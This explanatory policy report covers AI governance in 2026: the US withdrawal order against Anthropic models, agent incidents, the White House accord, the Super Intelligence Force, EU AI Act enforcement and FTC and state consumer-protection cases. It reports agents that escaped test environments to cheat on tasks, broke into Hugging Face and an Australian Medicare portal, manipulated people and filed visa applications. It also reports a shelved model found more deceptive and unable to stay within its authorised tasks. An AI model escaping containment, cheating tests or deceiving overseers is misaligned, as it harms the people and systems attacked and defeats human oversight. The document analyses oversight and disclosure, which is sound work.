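There is weak evidence both for and against the claim that the government favoured OpenAI over Anthropic. Anthropic, already in court against the Pentagon, received an order with criminal penalties and about ninety minutes' notice. It had to withdraw Fable 5 from all users for 19 days and Mythos 5 for two weeks. OpenAI received a request, had several conversations with cabinet members, and was able to keep serving selected customers through a preview. But GPT-5.6 was not yet on the market, so officials could ask for a delay, whereas Fable 5 was already in public use when they received the report of a jailbreak. Either retaliation or these different circumstances could explain the difference in treatment, and the government has withheld documents that might show which did.

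Anthropic, the company that suffered most from the June order, repeated on the evening of the withdrawal that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's harshest critics, likewise wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Both object that officials acted in 2026 without a transparent process laid down by law.

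## Agent incidents and the White House accord, July to December 2026

In the summer of 2026 the federal government relied mainly on testing models before release, which can miss a model that its developer never plans to release. In July OpenAI disclosed that such a model had led an attack on another company during an internal test. More cases soon emerged at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, involving agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. On 29 September six companies and President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord, and in October a new federal task force warned developers not to delay reporting incidents. Neither the accord nor the warning is legally binding.

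### The incidents and their disclosure

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | July, over six days | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
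| OpenAI agents on websites of two US agencies | Mid-2026 | – | – | Late September |
| Anthropic agents outside their test environments | July, in at least one case | – | – | From late July |
| Visa applications by an Anthropic test model | – | – | – | By mid-October |

On 16 July the model-hosting platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which linked the attack to OpenAI's models the next day. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6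 Sol. Both were being tested for hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, and the agents were looking for the test answers.

OpenAI had seen warning signs about six weeks before the attack, when one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. In early July agents overloaded an internal service. Security staff repaired it and let the tests resume. The managers in charge of the repair did not know how significant the messages were.

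About 700 agents took part in the attack, not the one or two first assumed, according to an independent review described in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The review came out on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's first statement. In a 28 July update to that statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other online services during the attack, and a few more during other tests.

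On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs, according to government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

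Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, called it "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). He also asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that the agent reached personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported the same day that the agent may have compromised three other Australian government systems.

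**US government websites.** In late September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites in mid-2026, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

Within days of OpenAI's July statement, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had escaped from test environments. They escaped to cheat on their tasks, according to METR, cited in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In one July incident, Anthropic agents manipulated people instead of hacking a company, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported another Anthropic incident on 10 September. By mid-October, it was public that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. This became the federal task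 force's first case, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

These are only the best-known cases. METR has documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies.

### Calls for a slowdown and a shelved model

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. By then OpenAI had also begun to require automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they used software tools in training or tests. Such monitors had not been running during the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Staff must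 now stop any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Leaders of both companies also called publicly for restraint. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for strong global standards on AI safeguards. Six days later he said on television that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and urged the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, by early December he had published a second essay under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

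OpenAI's most concrete act of restraint came on 28 September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

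OpenAI shelved the model four days after Albanese's announcement. The Seoul commitments of 2024 relied on companies to make this kind of decision, and it had a commercial cost. But outsiders cannot tell how bad the results were or whether OpenAI would have done the same in a quieter month. The day after OpenAI shelved the model, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

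### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six business leaders: Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, and Trump told federal agencies to use it in an executive order he signed the same day. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

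Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a source, that he began thinking about it the week before, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Meta had refused to sign the EU's much longer Code of Practice in 2025, so Zuckerberg's willingness to write this accord suggests that it commits Meta to less.

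The accord is one page long and describes "four layers of controls and auditing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote or describe most of its terms. Each company is to have:

- "robust internal controls";
- internal auditors (apparently the second layer, since the accord mentions their reports);
- an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work;
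- a committee of its board of directors to evaluate both sets of auditors' reports.

The accord also covers protections against models gaining unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It adds that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

The accord's most significant promise is the use of an external auditor. The White House pledges of 2023 had no equivalent, and California's legislators had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53. But under the accord each company designs the controls that its auditor examines, so it largely sets its own standard. If a company's only control on agents were a weekly review of their activity, an auditor could correctly report that the review took place every week, even though an agent could do great damage between reviews.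 Görgen also points out that the accord names no public authority to receive the reports or punish a company.

Some of the promises were not new. OpenAI, for example, already had a safety committee that could halt a release.

The accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if each side gives something in return and both intend to be legally bound. A moral obligation is seldom enough, and the president's signature does not change this. Zuckerberg's signature therefore does not allow a court to order Meta to hire an auditor.

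Breaking the accord could still have indirect legal consequences. A company that falsely and publicly claimed to have passed an independent audit might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It might also violate the federal consumer-protection law under which the FTC is investigating safety claims. The offence in both cases would be the false statement, so a company that openly abandoned the accord would face less legal risk than one that pretended to follow it.

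The White House presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Earlier that day Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

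### The Super Intelligence Force

When Trump announced the accord, he said that about ten people would watch over the companies. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the defence under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic over its limits on military use; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the FTC in 2025; and Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office the same year.

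The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. At the meeting the Force set three pieces of work in motion, according to Stan:

- **Risk report:** the president's science advisers will examine threats to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".
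- **Accord working group:** Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will lead a group on the accord.
- **Reporting system:** Michael will build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

That week the Force's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

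This warning does not create a legal duty, which would require a statute or a regulation based on one. According to the White House, participants in the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. A company that stayed silent would therefore not break the law merely by ignoring the Force. State law and the EU's Code of Practice do set deadlines, but SB 53's definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack.

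Companies still have reason to comply, because the administration has other powers over them and had already used purchasing rules and export controls against Anthropic. The government could also require reporting without a new law by using the Defense Production Act, as Biden did.

Up to early December, the Force's known work was the charter, the warning and the three assignments. More than two months of its 120 days remained, so it is too early to judge the reporting system, but its design matters. The delay in the Medicare case arose partly because OpenAI wrote to a general mailbox, where staff treated the message as a routine tip. A dedicated channel with someone on duty could have saved days, even if reporting remained voluntary.

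### Whether voluntary reporting works

Defenders of voluntary reporting can point to how much OpenAI has disclosed. It published a long account of the Hugging Face attack that included its own missed warnings, and it let outsiders investigate, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In July Greenblatt had published a long list of questions that OpenAI had not answered, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). He and two METR researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

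The corrections to OpenAI's first account can also count in its favour. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated changes do not show that public reporting failed, because they let readers see what a company knew and when. A company that feared punishment for every early mistake might say nothing until it was certain.

Critics see a pattern of late and partial disclosure. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the July attack, and people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the Medicare breach, Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News'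 *'Literally terrifying'* that the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening.

The Medicare case is a better test of that goodwill than the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had already disclosed its attack publicly and gone to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, so investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. The Australian government had not noticed the Medicare breach, and OpenAI might have kept it secret by saying nothing. OpenAI did report the breach, but took 83 days to do so.

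For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. Better monitoring might have helped, but a duty to report incidents promptly would not have, because such a duty normally begins when the company becomes aware of the incident. The remaining 29 days fell between OpenAI's internal record and its email. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking the facts, but the EU's Code allows only five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. A comparable deadline could have given Australia more than three weeks' extra warning.

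No one can tell from public evidence how often companies stay silent, because an incident that a developer hides and a victim never notices leaves no public trace. METR has proposed that companies log every case in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and that independent investigators examine the most serious cases. If outsiders could inspect those logs, they could compare what a company recorded with what it reported, but neither the accord's known terms nor the Force's warning gives them access.

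## The EU begins enforcement, August to December 2026

The US task force can ask developers to report incidents, but no federal law requires them to answer. The European Commission has had the legal power to require answers since 2 August 2026, when it began enforcing the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. By early December it had sent questions to more than 30 companies and was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. It had not announced any formal investigation, order or fine.

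### From a question to a fine

Article 91 lets the AI Office, acting for the Commission, demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, if the developer's answers are insufficient or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must give the evaluators access. Officials may also question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). If a simple majority of the Act's panel of independent scientists votes to send an alert about a model, the Commission can respond with information requests, evaluations and further measures, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

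Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. For a model that customers use over the internet, withdrawal and recall have much the same effect, because the developer can switch it off. Before an order, the Commission and the developer normally hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, according to Cornelißen.

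Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules, refusing access to a model, and giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request. Without penalties for withholding information, a developer with something to hide might do better to stay silent. Penalties for false answers also help the Commission when the original breach is hard to prove, since a false answer may be easier to prove.

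Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, so the most it could pay for one fine in 2026 is about

3% × $4.6 billion ≈ $138 million.

That is less than the company took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. For a fine in 2027, the relevant revenue would be that of 2026. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, so even without the other two quarters the maximum would be

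3% × ($11.6 billion + $17 billion) ≈ $858 million.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €50 million in sales could in theory be fined 30% of that. These are maximum fines, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted.

### The first requests

The AI Office appears to have first used Article 91 on 24 August, the date Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers under the Act, gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 26 August a Commission spokesman confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission repeated the figure on 1 September, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions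 dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Some sources date the first requests later than 24 August, but they may be giving the dates of these public statements.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described two sets of questions, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. The number of these developers is not public. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) draws on an interview with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. It applies the figure of more than 30 to the copyright questions and treats the security questions as a separate set for leading developers.

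The security questions covered:

- protection of models and the buildings that house them, including against theft by other AI systems;
- whether models run in environments they cannot break out of;
- what access outside evaluators get, and what the company does about their recommendations;
- how the company monitors use of a model after release.

The Commission did not name the recipients, and its statements do not make clear whether they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said in the interview that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. On 11 September Regnier said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic. But *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a month later Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced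 models around the world. That description would normally include both companies.

Most likely, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the August round, and both received formal requests in October. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies after the cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. The two developers with the best-known incidents were therefore probably among the last of the leading developers to face a formal demand, which may be because the AI Office had been getting information from them without one.

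### Incident reports, tips and tests

A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had privately reported their summer incidents to Brussels before the public found out, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. In the Hugging Face case, Brussels cannot have known much earlier, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own models only a day before it went public.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a website that Cornelißen places in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Regnier then told reporters that the Commission had "indeed received an incident report", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), but he would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known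 about the incident for weeks before they confirmed it. If the report reached the Commission in early September, OpenAI would have to explain the delay or argue that the incident was not serious enough to trigger the duty. Regnier also said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that a company must be precise about the measures it plans to take.

The Commission has also set up channels that do not depend on the developer, through which users can file complaints and employees can report suspected violations in confidence. These channels could reveal an incident that a company has recorded internally but not disclosed, as happened for 29 days in the Australian Medicare case. But many of the people who would notice such an incident work in the United States, where EU law gives them little protection if their employer finds out they reported it.

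By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The companies apparently gave it access voluntarily, since the Commission said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to them. The tests give European officials some evidence of their own about what these models can do, but less about how a developer contains its models during internal tests, where the summer's failures occurred.

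### Does the Act cover a model in internal testing?

In October, lawyers questioned whether the AI Act applied to the summer incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the dispute as the first test of the rules' limits. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model.

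The narrow reading starts from Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, a developer has no duties under the Act for a model it has never offered to anyone in the EU, whatever the model does during a test. Other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, would still apply. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, which is to let a university or start-up experiment without first preparing a regulatory file.

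The broad reading relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks arising from a model's development, its release on the market or its use. The mention of development would be nearly pointless if nothing before release could count. A developer must also notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the compute threshold, so some of the Act's duties plainly begin before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

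Supporters of the narrow reading can answer that "development" refers to how a company built a model it later put on the market. A flaw introduced in training, for example, may cause harm only after release. This reading gives the word a meaning without extending the Act to every experiment.

Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for a deliberate trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents acted on the open internet, but OpenAI meant them to stay inside the test environment, so the exception helps the Commission less than it first appears to.

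The Commission could make a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, to which OpenAI attributed a smaller part of the attack. OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, a week before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and the research exclusion is hard to apply to a model already on sale. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards than customers get. The outcome might then depend on whether the two versions count as one model.

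The narrow reading fits the text better for the unreleased research model, but the Commission may not need to win that point. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and they must have adequate security and a sound method of assessing risk for those models. If a company failed to notice what its agents were doing in a test, officials have good reason to ask whether the same staff and monitoring systems protect the models it sells. A case about those models would avoid most of the dispute over Article 2(8).

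It would also suit the available remedies, because the Commission cannot usefully withdraw or recall a model that was never on the market and would have to order better safeguards instead. Timing is another difficulty, because the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic escapes disclosed in July happened before the power to impose fines took effect on 2 August. The duties already applied, but either company could object that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. That objection would not apply to failings that continued into August, or to a misleading answer to a question sent in October.

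### Where the inquiries stand

The Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that escape control, whether developers can still monitor them, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Commission later pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about effects in the EU matters legally because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market.

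| Matter | Last known step | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to more than 30 companies | Letters of late August | No findings published |
| OpenAI, test incidents including Hugging Face | Formal request in October, further questions by late November | Commission assessing the reply |
| Anthropic, access to three outside organisations | Formal request in October, further questions by late November | Commission assessing the reply |
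| OpenAI, DseWiki | Incident report, confirmed in early September | No outcome announced |
| ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Under way by 10 September | No results published |

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc writes that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. Meta had also disclosed an escape in the summer, but no request to the company about that incident is publicly known.

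The Commission's four months of questions were slow compared with the US order of June 2026, which took two Anthropic models off the market within hours. But the Commission's procedure gives developers more protection. A developer can see which power officials are using, respond before they decide, and challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Delay is more serious when a model is already causing harm. The Commission has powers to restrict or withdraw a model in such cases but has not yet tried to use them.

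### The AI Office's capacity

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, and over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen gave the figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

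The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, though the comparison is rough because people outside the unit handle copyright and transparency. The office already has a heavy workload. It has to read the replies to its August letters and developers' safety frameworks and model reports, and supervise the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus added to its remit.

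Pour Demain and two other groups, The Future Society and CeSIA, later wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to be ready to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needs the means to check what developers report about themselves, such as their computing use and test results. To verify a test result, an official has to run the test again, which requires access to the model and enough computing power. The Commission has not yet publicly used Article 92 to demand either from a frontier AI developer.

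## Safety claims under consumer-protection law, 2024 to 2026

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models, but its general ban on deceiving customers also covers what a developer tells them about safety. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and their marketing. The same day, eight states sued OpenAI for misleading people about ChatGPT, and Texas and California followed within five weeks. By early December the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and no court was known to have ruled on the merits of the state cases.

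### When a safety claim is unlawful

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are behaving reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material, and it does not have to prove intent to deceive. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a claim made without one can be unlawful even if it turns out to be true.

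Claims are easiest to challenge when someone can check them. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text. A frontier AI developer's claims would be similarly checkable if it said that outside experts test every model before release, or that its hacking tests run on computers with no route to the internet.

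Advertisers have wide freedom to praise themselves with opinions nobody can measure, such as "We take safety seriously." But an opinion can imply facts. If a developer's own testers have reported serious dangers in a model and the developer still calls it safe, customers will reasonably assume that no such reports exist.

A forecast or promise is deceptive if the company did not believe it, had no reasonable basis for it or never intended to keep it. A later failure does not prove deception. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI more intelligent than people. It dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024. That is good evidence that OpenAI changed its plans, but not of what it intended in 2023, and the four years do not end until July 2027.

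A practice can also be unfair without any misleading statement. The FTC must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC has used this test against companies that failed to protect customers' data adequately.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how the test might apply to a developer's experiments. OpenAI's agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The owners of that data could not have avoided the intrusion, because they had no part in OpenAI's tests and no warning of them. Substantial injury is harder to show from five datasets, so the FTC would probably have to argue that such testing was likely to cause much more harm than it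 did. OpenAI could answer that hacking tests help to protect the public. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it does little to justify weak containment, whose main benefits are speed and lower cost.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering customers' money in court. The FTC can still obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

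### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

When a company changes a published commitment, it can be hard to tell whether it has broken a promise or honestly revised its policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors carried on. The FTC has not publicly accused Anthropic of deception over the change.

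A lawyer would first ask whether the promise was aimed at customers. Anthropic wrote the policy largely for researchers and officials but published it openly, and a bank choosing between Claude and a competitor might have considered it. The argument that the promise was material would be stronger if Anthropic's sales staff had used it to win contracts.

Changing a policy after more than two years does not show that Anthropic never meant to follow it in 2023. The first version said that the policy would change and set out how the board would approve revisions, so a careful reader had notice that the promise was not permanent. But few customers read the procedure for amendments, and a company cannot use small print to cancel a prominent promise.

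The promise to pause training was also conditional. Anthropic would have broken it by continuing to train in 2025 after its safety procedures had fallen behind, but nobody has established that this happened. After February 2026, the risk would come from outdated statements. A brochure that still told customers Anthropic would pause on its own would be misleading even if the new policy was on the company's website.

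The FTC's closest precedent is a 2004 privacy case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The FTC accused the company of promising not to share customers' data, then changing its policy and applying the new version to data it already held. The comparison is weak because Gateway's customers could not take back their data, whereas most of Anthropic's customers can stop using Claude if they dislike Anthropic's new policy. Customers with long contracts may be an exception.

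On the public facts, an open change of policy is a poor basis for a deception case. There is also a practical reason not to sue over every revision, since companies would respond by publishing fewer or vaguer commitments. California's SB 53 addresses the problem more directly by requiring large developers to explain any material change to their frameworks. But neither SB 53 nor consumer-protection law stops a developer from weakening a commitment just when it would become expensive to keep.

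### The FTC's path to the frontier developers

The FTC's early AI cases were against small companies. In September 2024 it announced five of them under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Three other cases involved schemes that promised customers easy income with the help of AI.

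The fifth case, against the writing tool Rytr, was more contentious. The FTC objected that customers could use Rytr to produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He later became chair, and in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against the company. His record suggests he would be more comfortable with a case about a developer's own false statements than with one about how customers might misuse its model.

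In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven larger companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and what they told parents about the risks. It used the same study power as in its inquiry into cloud partnerships.

An FTC official confirmed a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers on 30 September 2026, one day after the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. But the agents may not have prompted it. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC launched the investigation before OpenAI's model escaped, and the official said Ferguson was already concerned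 about the companies. The July attack made the matter more urgent.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. These are similar to subpoenas, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. A person familiar with the demands told Axios that each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Having all of this would let investigators compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time, as a deception case requires. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

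The FTC has not publicly explained why it included the evaluator METR. The most likely reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used METR to investigate their incidents, so it may hold evidence missing from the companies' own accounts. Companies also cite such investigations to reassure the public, so METR's access and independence are relevant. METR is probably more useful as a witness than as a target, because Section 5 does not reach most genuine nonprofits. Still, other evaluators may hesitate to examine a developer if the work could bring them a long legal demand.

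An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas on 15 October but would not comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands to outside organisations were to follow. By early December the FTC had announced no complaint or settlement, and no executive's testimony had become public.

Ferguson has said the country should look to existing laws before passing new ones on AI. He has also suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in hacking tests that lead to real attacks. Section 5 suits the first idea better than the second. It has no size threshold, so it covers a start-up's false claims as well as OpenAI's. But it protects consumers, and the victims of an escaped agent may be companies or governments that never bought anything from the developer.

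### The states' suits against OpenAI

State consumer-protection laws resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, but many let an attorney general seek penalties for a first violation. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman as a defendant.

| Filed in 2026 | State | Main legal claims | Remedies sought include |
|---|---|---|---|
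| 1 June | Florida | Deceptive practices, public nuisance, breach of a duty of care | An end to claims that ChatGPT is safe; limits on collecting children's data |
| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Consumer-protection law; privacy law in some states | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages; in some cases, limits on developing advanced models |
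| 23 October | Texas | Deceptive trade practices | Up to $10,000 per violation; a ban on minors using ChatGPT; outside approval of new models |
| 16 November | California | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Safer testing; up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant; restitution and surrender of profits |

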